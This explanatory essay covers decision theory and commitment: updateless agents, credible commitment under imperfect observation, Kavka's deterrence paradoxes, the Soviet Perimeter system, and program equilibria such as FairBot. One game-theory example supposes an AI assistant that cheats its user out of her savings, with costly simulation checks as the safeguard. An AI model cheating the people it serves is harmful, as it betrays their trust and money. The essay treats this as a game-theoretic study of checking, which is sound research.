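Now suppose that the true value, whichever it is, also applies to what the AI would have made if the other value had been true. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbours". Always making rainbows then has an expected value of 100, because there is an even chance that rainbows are worth 100 in each of the two possible universes. Making the right thing in each universe still has an expected value of only 95. The AI therefore makes rainbows, even after learning that its makers want puppies.

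Demski's remedy is to treat the choice of policy as a bargain between the two hypotheses. The AI takes what an ordinary updating agent would do as the default, then chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that default, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. Here the default gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Any change that helped one would hurt the other, so the default stands and people who value puppies get puppies. The method fails if the AI also considers two hypotheses with exactly opposite utility functions. Those two can never both gain, so the product can't rise above zero, even for a policy that would benefit all the other hypotheses, and the method gives no basis for preferring that policy.

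One reader objected that if each hypothesis is indifferent to which universe its goods are in, the AI should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the makers actually value an even mixture. But if they definitely value one or the other, and the odds only reflect uncertainty about which, Demski thinks the AI should serve their true values. Most people who say they don't yet know what they want seem to mean that they have definite values they haven't yet identified, and they would not want an earlier self to average over the possibilities.

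### Possibilities the earlier self never considered

So far, the earlier self has at least considered the truth as a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when its earlier self did not. Ordinary updating does not help either, because someone who is certain that either X or Y is true has given any third possibility a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence will raise it.

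Their answer distinguishes two kinds of discovery. If you learn which of the possibilities you had considered is actual, you keep judging policies by your prior, as any updateless agent does. If you become aware of a possibility you had never considered, you work out what prior you should have had at the start, had you been aware of it, and switch to whichever policy still open to you is best by that prior. A "closed-minded" agent keeps its original plan in both cases, even though that plan may no longer make sense, for example if the agent discovers that the rules of a game forbid its intended move.

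They illustrate this with Chicken, in which Alice and another driver head towards each other, and each can either swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. The other driver moves first, but he can predict Alice's policy perfectly. She loses nothing if he swerves and she dares, 1 if she swerves after he dares, and 10 if they crash. At first she does not consider that he might do anything except make the best response to his prediction. So she plans to dare whatever he does, expecting him to foresee this and swerve.

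Then the other driver dares, and Alice realizes for the first time that some drivers dare no matter what. Suppose she concludes that she should have assigned a probability p from the start to the other driver being reckless in this way. Always daring would then have been worth −10p, since she would crash only with a reckless driver. Swerving whenever the other driver dares would have been worth −1, because a calculating driver would foresee it and dare too. So she should swerve if p is greater than 1/10.

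If she settles on p = 1/2, always daring is worth −5, so she swerves. If she settles on p = 1/20, it is worth −0.5, so she drives on and crashes. She crashes even though she can work out that the other driver must be reckless, since a calculating one would have foreseen her daring and swerved. She learns from this only which possibility is actual, so her policy doesn't change. An agent that updated in the ordinary way would swerve in both cases, and a closed-minded one would crash in both.

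Open-mindedness can be exploited. If a calculating driver knows that Alice will think of reckless drivers as soon as he dares, and will then swerve, he has good reason to dare. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues consider a more guarded rule, under which Alice ignores a new possibility if taking it into account would let someone exploit her. But at p = 1/2, that rule has her dare at an expected loss of 5 to avoid a loss of 1, and they prefer to accept the exploitation.

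Readers of *Open-minded updatelessness* raised two main objections. One reader argued that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, and that Alice should instead have allowed for the chance that her picture of her opponents was wrong. The reply was that a catch-all for "something I haven't thought of" might well make her more cautious, but would not tell her what to do once she had thought of it. Daniel Kokotajlo found the reconstructed prior "fishy" because, if others can change it by doing something unexpected, they have a reason to behave strangely to influence you, and you are open to manipulation again. The reply was that they can only make you aware of things you would have wanted to be aware of from the start.

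That answer assumes Alice gives the new possibility the right weight. She swerves if p = 1/2 and crashes if p = 1/20, and there is no agreed method for choosing between these values. A popular suggestion, "reverse Bayesianism", keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities fixed, but it doesn't determine how much weight the new one should get. Macé and colleagues also cite work by Mahtani and by Steele and Stefánsson arguing that even the old odds may have to change, since a new possibility can be evidence about the others. An open-minded agent is no longer bound by its first prior, but it still depends on the principles it uses to construct the next one.

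### Deciding before the reasoning is finished

An agent can also have thought of every relevant possibility but not worked out the consequences of what it knows. The digit of pi in Soto's example is uncertain only to someone who has not calculated it. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) points out that thinking longer is a kind of updating. An updateless agent therefore has to decide how much to think before it fixes its policy.

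Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposed a procedure for this. It uses a "logical inductor", an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent will eventually run it for n stages, but first does something else:

1. It runs the inductor for a much smaller number of stages, f(n), such as the logarithm of n.
2. It uses the inductor's beliefs at that point to choose a policy, which is a program for turning later conclusions into an action.
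3. It runs the inductor up to stage n and does what the policy prescribes.

If n is a million and f(n) is the logarithm to base 2, the agent chooses its policy after about 20 stages. Suppose Omega uses a digit of pi that takes more than 20 stages to compute. At stage 20 the agent still considers both results equally likely, so it adopts a policy of paying, and it pays even if it later calculates that it lost. If the digit were easier to compute, the agent would know the result before choosing a policy and would refuse to pay.

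If f grows more slowly, the agent pays in more of these cases but chooses its policy with worse beliefs. Demski regards this as a trade-off and offers no principle for settling it. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible", because a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything before it has run for long. Deciding early would do no harm if the agent could choose to defer the decision and knew when to do so, but then its early beliefs would have to be good enough for it to tell how unreliable they were.

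Richard Ngo suggested adding another level, with an even briefer period of thought to decide how to use the brief one. Soto replied that extra levels give more protection against learning too much too soon, but put a still more ignorant self in charge of the first choice. Someone replying to Soto's argument suggested being updateless about observations but always acting on the results of calculation. Such an agent would do badly when Omega used digits of pi, but the proponent thought this loss was acceptable because such cases are probably rare. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information, and Demski is also uncomfortable treating them so differently. Still, for an agent that can't trust its early reasoning, it seems reasonable to give up some unusual bets in order to be able to think.

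A good choice of f would not solve every problem. In a problem called Troll Bridge, an agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. The agent sometimes acts at random to learn, and if it crosses during one of these experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets nothing. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to nothing. It would then cross only as an experiment, the troll would blow up the bridge, and what it had proved would be true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can also prove the statement itself. So the agent eventually proves that crossing leads to nothing, and it then stays put except when experimenting, however slowly f grows. Demski only sketched this argument, and Paul Christiano doubted that it works.

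### What firmness costs

A commitment that can't respond to later learning is costly even when nobody is making predictions. Suppose that locking money away is worth $500 to one of Strotz's savers in a normal year. There is also a one in ten chance of an emergency, in which being unable to reach the money costs $2,000. The lock is then worth

0.9 × $500 − 0.1 × $2,000 = $250

An escape clause that opens the account in an emergency would avoid the $2,000 loss, but the saver may also use it when there is no emergency. If this happens in a fraction q of normal years, and the saver then gets no benefit from the lock, the commitment is worth $450 × (1 − q). This is more than the $250 the lock is worth without the clause only if q is less than 4/9, so a saver who would treat most temptations as emergencies should choose the lock without the clause.

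Open-minded updatelessness is a commitment that allows exceptions for new possibilities but not for ordinary news. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, gives some reason to think that rare exceptions do little harm. Weinstein considers people who update in the standard way until their model of the world fails a test, and then replace it. This makes them inconsistent over time, so a bookmaker could offer them a "Dutch book", a set of bets that they would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Weinstein proves that if they rarely change models, any such guaranteed loss must be small.

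Alice can't rely on her exceptions being rare, though, because a calculating driver can trigger one whenever he likes. Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only if staying open took too much computation, if it might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or if others would respond better to a fixed policy.

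## What makes a commitment credible to others

Other people can respond to a fixed policy only if they learn of it before they act. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Schelling with the point that a commitment brings a strategic advantage only if it is irreversible and the other side receives reliable news of it. A credible commitment therefore needs an agent who will carry it out and others who can tell that the agent will do so.

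A commitment can fail for any one of three reasons: it isn't binding, the opponent can't see it, or the opponent sees it too late. The strategist Herman Kahn described a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window so that the other driver has to swerve. If the wheel is a spare, the first driver can still swerve, and an opponent who suspects this will drive straight on. If the wheel is real but the night is too dark for the opponent to see it, the opponent doesn't know that the first driver can no longer swerve. If the opponent sees the wheel fly out when the cars are already too close to turn, they crash even though the commitment was real and visible.

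### How well the driver must read faces

The hitchhiker's driver has so far read faces perfectly. Suppose instead that he judges correctly with probability p, both for people who will pay and for people who won't, and that he picks up only those who look as if they will pay. Let V be the value of rescue and c the fare. Someone who will pay can expect p(V − c), and someone who won't can expect (1 − p)V, because they get a ride only when the driver makes a mistake. Paying is the better policy when

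p(V − c) > (1 − p)V, or p > V / (2V − c)

With a rescue worth $1,000,000 and a fare of $1,000, the threshold is about 0.50025, so the driver needs to predict only slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold rises with the fare, reaching 2/3 when the fare is half the value of rescue and approaching 1 as the fare approaches the full value.

The formula assumes that the driver acts on his reading of the hitchhiker's face, but he may have no reason to. Suppose half of all stranded people would pay. If the driver is right with probability 0.50025, he can expect $500.25 from someone who looks honest and $499.75 from someone who looks dishonest. If he cares only about the money, he will treat them differently only when the trip costs him between $499.75 and $500.25. Otherwise he picks up everyone or no one, and being willing to pay doesn't help the hitchhiker. A driver who is right 75 per cent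 of the time expects $750 and $250, so his reading affects his choice over a much wider range of costs.

### Gauthier's translucent population

In the desert, only the hitchhiker has to earn trust. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier considered the prisoner's dilemma, in which both people must earn trust. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. "Straightforward maximizers" always defect, while "constrained maximizers" cooperate with people they expect to cooperate and defect against everyone else.

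Constrained maximizers would cooperate with each other and do better than straightforward maximizers if people could see each other's dispositions, but straightforward maximizers would take advantage of them if dispositions were hidden. Gauthier thought people are translucent, meaning that others can identify their dispositions "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork".

He gave a value of 1 to defecting against someone who cooperates and 0 to cooperating with someone who defects. Mutual defection is worth u₁ and mutual cooperation u₂, with u₁ < u₂ and both between 0 and 1. The rest depends on three quantities:

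- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
- m is the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and cooperate.
- x is the probability that a straightforward maximizer will take advantage of a constrained one when they meet.

The two dispositions then have these expected values:

Constrained: u₁ + r × m × (u₂ − u₁) − (1 − r) × x × u₁

Straightforward: u₁ + r × x × (1 − u₁)

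So constrained maximizers do better when

m/x > (1 − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁) + (1 − r)u₁ / (r(u₂ − u₁))

In Gauthier's example, u₁ is 1/3, u₂ is 2/3 and r is 1/2, so m/x must exceed 3. He supposed that constrained maximizers cooperate in two-thirds of their encounters with each other and avoid exploitation in four-fifths of their encounters with everyone else. The ratio is then 10/3, just above the requirement, and constrained maximizers have a small advantage, with an expected utility of about 0.411 against 0.400 for the others. If only one person in ten were a constrained maximizer, the ratio would have to exceed 11.

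These probabilities are not independent, since both depend on how well people read each other. Suppose everyone does so with the same accuracy, a. Constrained maximizers, who are half the population, cooperate with one of their own kind with probability a and with a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − a. Another person's cooperation is worth 2/3, so the expected gain in others' cooperation from being constrained is ½ × ⅔ × (2a − 1). A constrained maximizer cooperates in half of all encounters and loses 1/3 each time, for an expected loss of 1/6. The gain therefore exceeds the loss only if a is above 3/4. This threshold is much higher than the hitchhiker's, because the hitchhiker pays a thousandth of what the driver's trust is worth, while Gauthier's cooperators give up half of what another person's cooperation is worth.

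Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation and examining the limits on its probabilities, but still rejected Gauthier's conclusion. Franssen argued that the calculation may apply only to one rational person entering a population of people who simply follow rules. This objection is serious because r depends on what people choose if everyone chooses a disposition strategically. If almost everyone is a straightforward maximizer, nobody gains by being the first to change.

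### Why empty threats fail

Game theorists have a formal test for whether someone would carry out a commitment. It refines the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. A strategy specifies what a player would do even in situations that never arise, so a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works numerically through an example by the economist Kyle Bagwell. The easiest way to picture it is as two firms in one market, a leader and a follower. The leader can expand or hold back, and the follower can give way or compete. The leader's payoff is listed first.

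| | Follower gives way | Follower competes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds back | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and the follower choose at the same time, the leader holds back, because that earns it 1 more whatever the follower does. The follower then competes, and both get 4. If the leader can move first and the follower sees the move, the leader expands. The follower's best response is to give way, and the leader gets 5. Economists call this gain a first-mover advantage.

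Suppose the follower announces that it will compete whatever the leader does. A leader that believes this will hold back, because that earns it 4 instead of 3, and the follower never has to act against its own interest. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the leader expanded anyway, the follower would earn 1 by competing and 2 by giving way.

In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, which rules out such threats. A subgame is the part of a game that remains after some point. Subgame perfection requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. The follower's threat fails this requirement in the subgame that begins once the leader has expanded, so in the only subgame perfect equilibrium the leader expands and the follower gives way.

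A bare promise to the driver in the desert fails the same test, because the hitchhiker's best move once in the city is to keep the money. Schelling's house buyer passes it because the bet changes the payoffs so that refusing a higher price is the buyer's best response. Gauthier and McClennen would call the test too strict, because it assumes that rational people always choose act by act.

### Commitments that others see imperfectly

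The leader gains by moving first only if the follower sees the move. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) shows that even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the first-mover advantage.

Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is right 99 times in 100. If the follower is certain that the leader has expanded, it will treat any contrary report as a mistake and give way. But then the leader could hold back and get 6 instead of 5. So there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to expand. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomizes is the one from the simultaneous game, where both get 4.

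Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomize. In one such equilibrium of Bagwell's example, the leader expands 99 per cent of the time. A report that it has held back is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower expects the same payoff whether or not it gives way. It gives way after about 49 per cent of such reports and after every report of expansion, which makes the leader indifferent between its two moves. The leader averages about 4.99, almost the full value of commitment. Because the leader occasionally holds back, the follower has a reason to pay attention to the reports, and this gives the leader a reason to expand.

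Turocy's calculations show that a high-commitment equilibrium of this kind exists as long as reports are at least 75 per cent accurate. This matches the threshold in Gauthier's evenly divided population because, in both cases, the gain from the hoped-for response is twice the loss from making the commitment. But there is also an equilibrium in which the leader rarely expands, so the theory is incomplete without some further reason to expect the better one.

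Huck and Müller tested this in a laboratory with a similar game. Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. With 1 per cent noise, 13 leaders committed themselves in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. When followers could see the leader's move perfectly, it fell from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller attributed partly to boredom. In the noisy versions, experience therefore moved people towards commitment, the opposite of what Bagwell's result would suggest, although fewer leaders committed at first when the signal was noisier.

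In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the theoretical reply to games with more players. They found that, except for special combinations of payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome approximately survives a little noise.

Observing a commitment may also be costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that, in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader leaves everyone with the payoffs they would get if observation were impossible. The value of commitment returns if the players are not perfectly rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that it can also survive among rational players in a contest where the second mover chooses how precise a signal to pay for.

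*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which checking costs money. Alice can let a company's AI assistant manage her savings of $100,000. If the company is honest, each side gains $25,000. If it cheats, it takes $150,000, including all her savings. For $7,000, she can first run the assistant's code in a test environment to see what it will do. In one equilibrium, the company usually cheats and Alice doesn't use the assistant. In another, the company cheats 7 per cent of the time, and Alice checks five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. She then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Alice would have no reason to pay for checks if the company never cheated, but the company would cheat if she never checked.

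### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Five years before the toxin puzzle, Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. Yet if the attack came, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might even destroy humanity. The nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to go through with it. Kavka drew three conclusions about such cases:

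- It can be right to form an intention to do something that one knows it would be wrong to do. The intention affects the adversary directly, and if it succeeds, the act never takes place.
- A rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, because they would see conclusive reasons against carrying it out. A vengeful agent could, so being good prevents a person from doing the right thing.
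- It can therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt themselves, perhaps through a programme of re-education, until they care more about retribution than about innocent lives.

Kavka argued that a defender can bluff while trying to acquire a deterrent intention, and keep bluffing if the attempt fails. This was his answer to the objection that bluffing is easier than changing one's character. When the disaster is large enough, even a slightly better chance of preventing it justifies the attempt. He accepted that few real situations would meet all his conditions, since bluffing is usually promising. *Devils Bargains*, a reply to Kavka, adds that forming a deterrent intention may also be wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as that it is too risky or unlikely to work.

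Kavka noted that a defender who can't credibly threaten retaliation might hand control of it to a person known to be eager for revenge, or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. A defender who has neither might instead corrupt their own values so that their future self would be willing to retaliate.

### Doomsday machines and Dead Hand

Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, traces the first known mention of a doomsday machine to a 1950 radio broadcast by the physicist Leo Szilard, who described hydrogen bombs that could cover the world in radioactive dust. He suggested that a country might threaten to detonate them to stop an invasion. An automatic device removes the doubt about whether anyone would retaliate, but it deters only people who know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built such a device and plans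 to announce it on Monday, but American bombers are already on their way.

Soviet planners understood the point. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes an internal document from 1985 in which Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official, complained that a proposal for fully automated retaliation had not received enough attention. He added in parentheses that it should come "with a notification to the adversary". The Soviet Union never built that system. It did build one called Perimeter, which many people call Dead Hand. In Thompson's account, it works as follows:

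1. A high official switches it on during a crisis.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. If the sensors register an attack, the system checks its communication links to the General Staff. If any still work and there are no further signs of attack for a period of perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, the authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
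5. If that person gives the order, special rockets take off and radio launch commands to the surviving missiles.

Accounts differ about how automatic Perimeter is. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that the rest was "totally automated". In a 1984 test he described, a communications rocket relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then fired. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* treats Perimeter as a communication system with no automatic response. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped build Perimeter, told Thompson that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs. When Thompson asked whether he would give the order himself, Yarynich said he didn't know. A human in the bunker guards against accidents but also brings back the problem Kavka described, because by the time that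 person has to decide, the attack that the threat was meant to deter has already happened.

From 1961 to 1990, the United States kept aircraft in the air whose crews could order a retaliatory launch, and it told the Soviets about them. The Soviets kept Perimeter secret. Thompson found no evidence that senior officials in the Reagan administration had heard of it, and the lead Soviet arms negotiator said he hadn't been told either. One reason for the secrecy was fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. People interviewed by ABC News for *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* also mentioned this fear.

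Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. After American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes' warning of an attack. A leader who feared losing the ability to respond might launch on a false alarm. With Perimeter switched on, the same leader could wait to see whether any warheads exploded. On this account, the commitment had to be credible to Soviet leaders, who knew about it before they had to choose. The explanation comes from former insiders, one of whom was proud of the system, but it fits the secrecy much better than the idea that Perimeter was meant to deter the Americans.

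Perimeter attracted attention again in September 2026, when Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) described a large construction project at a Russian command bunker in the Urals. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) accepts that Russia has significantly upgraded the site but argues that it can't have reactivated Perimeter, because the system was never permanently switched off. He sees no sign that the upgrade changes the basic principles of Russian command and control. Since the early 1970s, Soviet forces had planned mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack, which requires a command system that can survive one.

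### Threats and promises

A threat can cost less than a promise because you don't have to carry it out if it works, whereas you have to pay what you promised. Suppose the other side does what you want with probability s. A threat that would cost you h to carry out has an expected cost of (1 − s)h, and a promise to pay c has an expected cost of s × c. If s is 0.95, a promise of $1,000 costs $950 on average, while a threat that would cost $10,000 to carry out costs $500 on average.

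People have a reason to make threats larger than they need to be, because a threat has to be carried out only if it fails. Every extra dollar in a promise costs nearly a dollar if the promise is likely to work, but enlarging a threat seems to have almost no downside as long as it succeeds. The downside appears in the rare failures, and for a nuclear power a single failure could do more harm than all the successes did good.

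Others also learn less from a successful threat than from a kept promise. People are tempted to break a promise after getting what they wanted from it, as the hitchhiker is once safely home, so each payment is evidence of reliability. The temptation to abandon a threat comes only after it has failed. If the threat succeeds, nobody finds out whether it was a bluff, so even a long peace doesn't show whether the side making the threat intended to retaliate.

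Most threats also contain a promise not to carry them out if the target complies. A blackmailer's victim has no reason to pay unless payment will keep the secret safe, and a blackmailer who is likely to come back for more is offering very little. A nuclear power has to convince its adversary that an attack would bring retaliation and that restraint would not bring an attack anyway. Announcing Perimeter might have helped the Soviets do both, since a country that is sure it can strike back after a surprise attack has less reason to strike first.

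## Commitments that depend on each other's content

Suppose two people each say "I will if you will". Both keep their word if both act, and also if neither does, so the two statements don't determine which will happen. Anyone who tries to work it out reasons in a circle, because each person's action depends on the other's.

Researchers have studied this circle most precisely for computer programs, which can read each other's text and follow their own to the letter. The usual setting is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, your own listed first:

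| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explained the game as a choice between taking $1 for yourself and giving the other player $3. Two self-interested people who choose directly end up with $1 each.

In the program version, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and then cooperates or defects on its owner's behalf. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game.

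### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the idea to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004) later presented it again, and Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium".

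If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The program avoids the circle because it compares the two programs' texts without predicting what either will do.

To make the comparison, the program needs its own text. It might seem that no text can contain a complete copy of itself, since the copy would need to contain another copy, and so on. But a text can contain instructions for rebuilding itself, as in this English example:

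Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will write the whole line again. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. The exact-match program can use the same method to rebuild its own text before making the comparison.

Tennenholtz also proved a "folk theorem", which in game theory means a result about which payoffs equilibria can support. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) state it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs if and only if the players could produce it by choosing their actions independently, perhaps at random, and every player gets at least their minimax payoff. The minimax payoff is the most a player can get when the others do all they can to keep that player's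 payoff low.

In the prisoner's dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, because a player whose opponent always defects can get 1 by defecting too. Suppose the two programs check for each other's agreed text, defect if it is missing, and otherwise follow a deal in which you always cooperate and the other player cooperates 60 per cent of the time. You get 1.8 on average and the other player gets 3.4. You have no reason to back out, since you would then get only 1. The other player could cooperate as little as a third of the time before you would do equally well by defecting. Mutual defection is also a program equilibrium. So the theorem shows that conditional commitments make cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle which of many deals to write into their programs.

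If one program contains an extra space, the texts differ and both programs defect. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the same thing happens if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but two people working separately would almost never produce the same one. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call the program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

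A player could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would have to work out in advance which ones to trust. Looser checks are easy to fool. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which some programs looked for particular words in their opponents' text. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

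A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its author wrote it. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its answer. This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But if both players submit such a program, the first has to run the second, which has to run the first, and so on forever, so neither gives an answer.

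A program can instead prove something about the other program without running it. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as these axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

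Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is hard to guess. Each program's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or supported the right one with an invalid argument.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which also appeared in the Troll Bridge problem. In symbols, with □P for "there is a proof of P", the theorem says that if the axioms prove □P → P, they also prove P. Now let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The derivation, which Vladimir Slepnev found first, runs as follows:

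1. □A → B and □B → A. This is how the programs work, since each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Since the axioms prove every line, there is a proof that each program cooperates. Both searches find one, and both programs cooperate.

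Löb's theorem does the surprising work here, and its own proof depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Let M be the statement that both programs cooperate. By the same sort of trick that produces a quine, one can write a sentence S that means "If S has a proof, then M". Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline the argument, which in full goes like this:

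1. Suppose S has a proof. Checking that proof gives a further proof, of the statement that S has a proof.
2. Together, these two proofs yield a proof of M, because S says that M follows if S has a proof.
3. If M has a proof, then M is true, by line 4 of the derivation above.
4. So if S has a proof, then M. This is exactly what S says, so the argument so far has proved S.
5. S therefore has a proof, and M follows.

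The argument never follows one program's search into the other's, so the regress doesn't arise. It depends only on the conditions under which the programs cooperate, so two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different axioms.

Critch thinks FairBot raises a problem for causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Critch argues that neither could do better by printing "defect", even though neither printout can affect the other, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A causal theorist who is choosing which program to submit can agree, because that choice comes before the other program reads the submitted text and so affects what the other program does.

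### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described cannot be written as a program, because no algorithm can always tell whether a statement has a proof. A real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch considered a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. If k is very small, no relevant proof is short enough, so two such programs defect. To show that they cooperate when k is large, Critch needed a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length.

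Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Critch's theorem says that

if the axioms prove that, for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is some threshold above which they prove p(k) for every k.

The function f sets the length of proof allowed for each k. With an efficient proof system, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, because a single general argument covers every large k. To apply that argument to a particular program, the proof only has to include the program's limit, which takes 20 binary digits for a million and 30 for a billion. The limit on the search therefore grows much faster than the length of the proof the program needs to find.

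For two FairBots with the same limit k, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) is k. A proof of cooperation within the limit would make them cooperate, so the condition holds and they cooperate once k is large enough. Critch extends the result to different programs with different limits, provided each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and searches further when the other program's text is longer.

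Even with the theorem, the search for a proof can be slow. A program that tries every possible string in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the order doesn't matter, so a program could try the proof of mutual cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. But that proof has to fit the details of both programs, which makes this faster approach somewhat less flexible. Cooper and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program as opaque as a large neural network.

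### Friendly policies that end in defection

Nothing in the derivation depends on cooperation being good for the players. If "cooperate" and "defect" swapped places throughout, the same argument would show that both programs defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell used this to find several policies whose results are the opposite of what one might expect. The table shows what happens when each policy meets a copy of itself and has a long enough search:

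| The program looks for a proof that | If it finds one | If it finds none | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other cooperates (FairBot) | It cooperates | It defects | Both cooperate |
| The other defects | It defects | It cooperates | Both defect |
| If it cooperates, so will the other | It cooperates | It defects | Both cooperate |
| If it cooperates, the other will defect | It defects | It cooperates | Both defect |

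The policy in the second row cooperates by default and never exploits anyone, whereas FairBot defects by default. Yet two programs that follow the second-row policy defect against each other, while two FairBots cooperate. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science about FairBot, around 95 per cent thought the search would end without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

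The trusting policy does lead to cooperation if the search is short. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of that fact fits into ten characters. Two trusting programs therefore cooperate at low limits but begin to defect when the limits are high enough for them to analyse each other well.

The policy in the third row is the closest to "I will if you will". Against an exact copy, it is trivial to prove that "if this program cooperates, then that program cooperates", because both halves describe the same program facing the same opponent. Against FairBot, the proof needs Löb's theorem, but the two still cooperate. Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that FairBot would defect against the trusting program while the trusting program cooperated.

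The same reasoning may apply to organizations. Two institutions could inspect each other's rules, staff and culture, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. If each has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, the prediction is self-fulfilling and needs no enforcement. An institution whose policy is to cooperate unless it predicts that the other will defect should change that policy before allowing the inspection.

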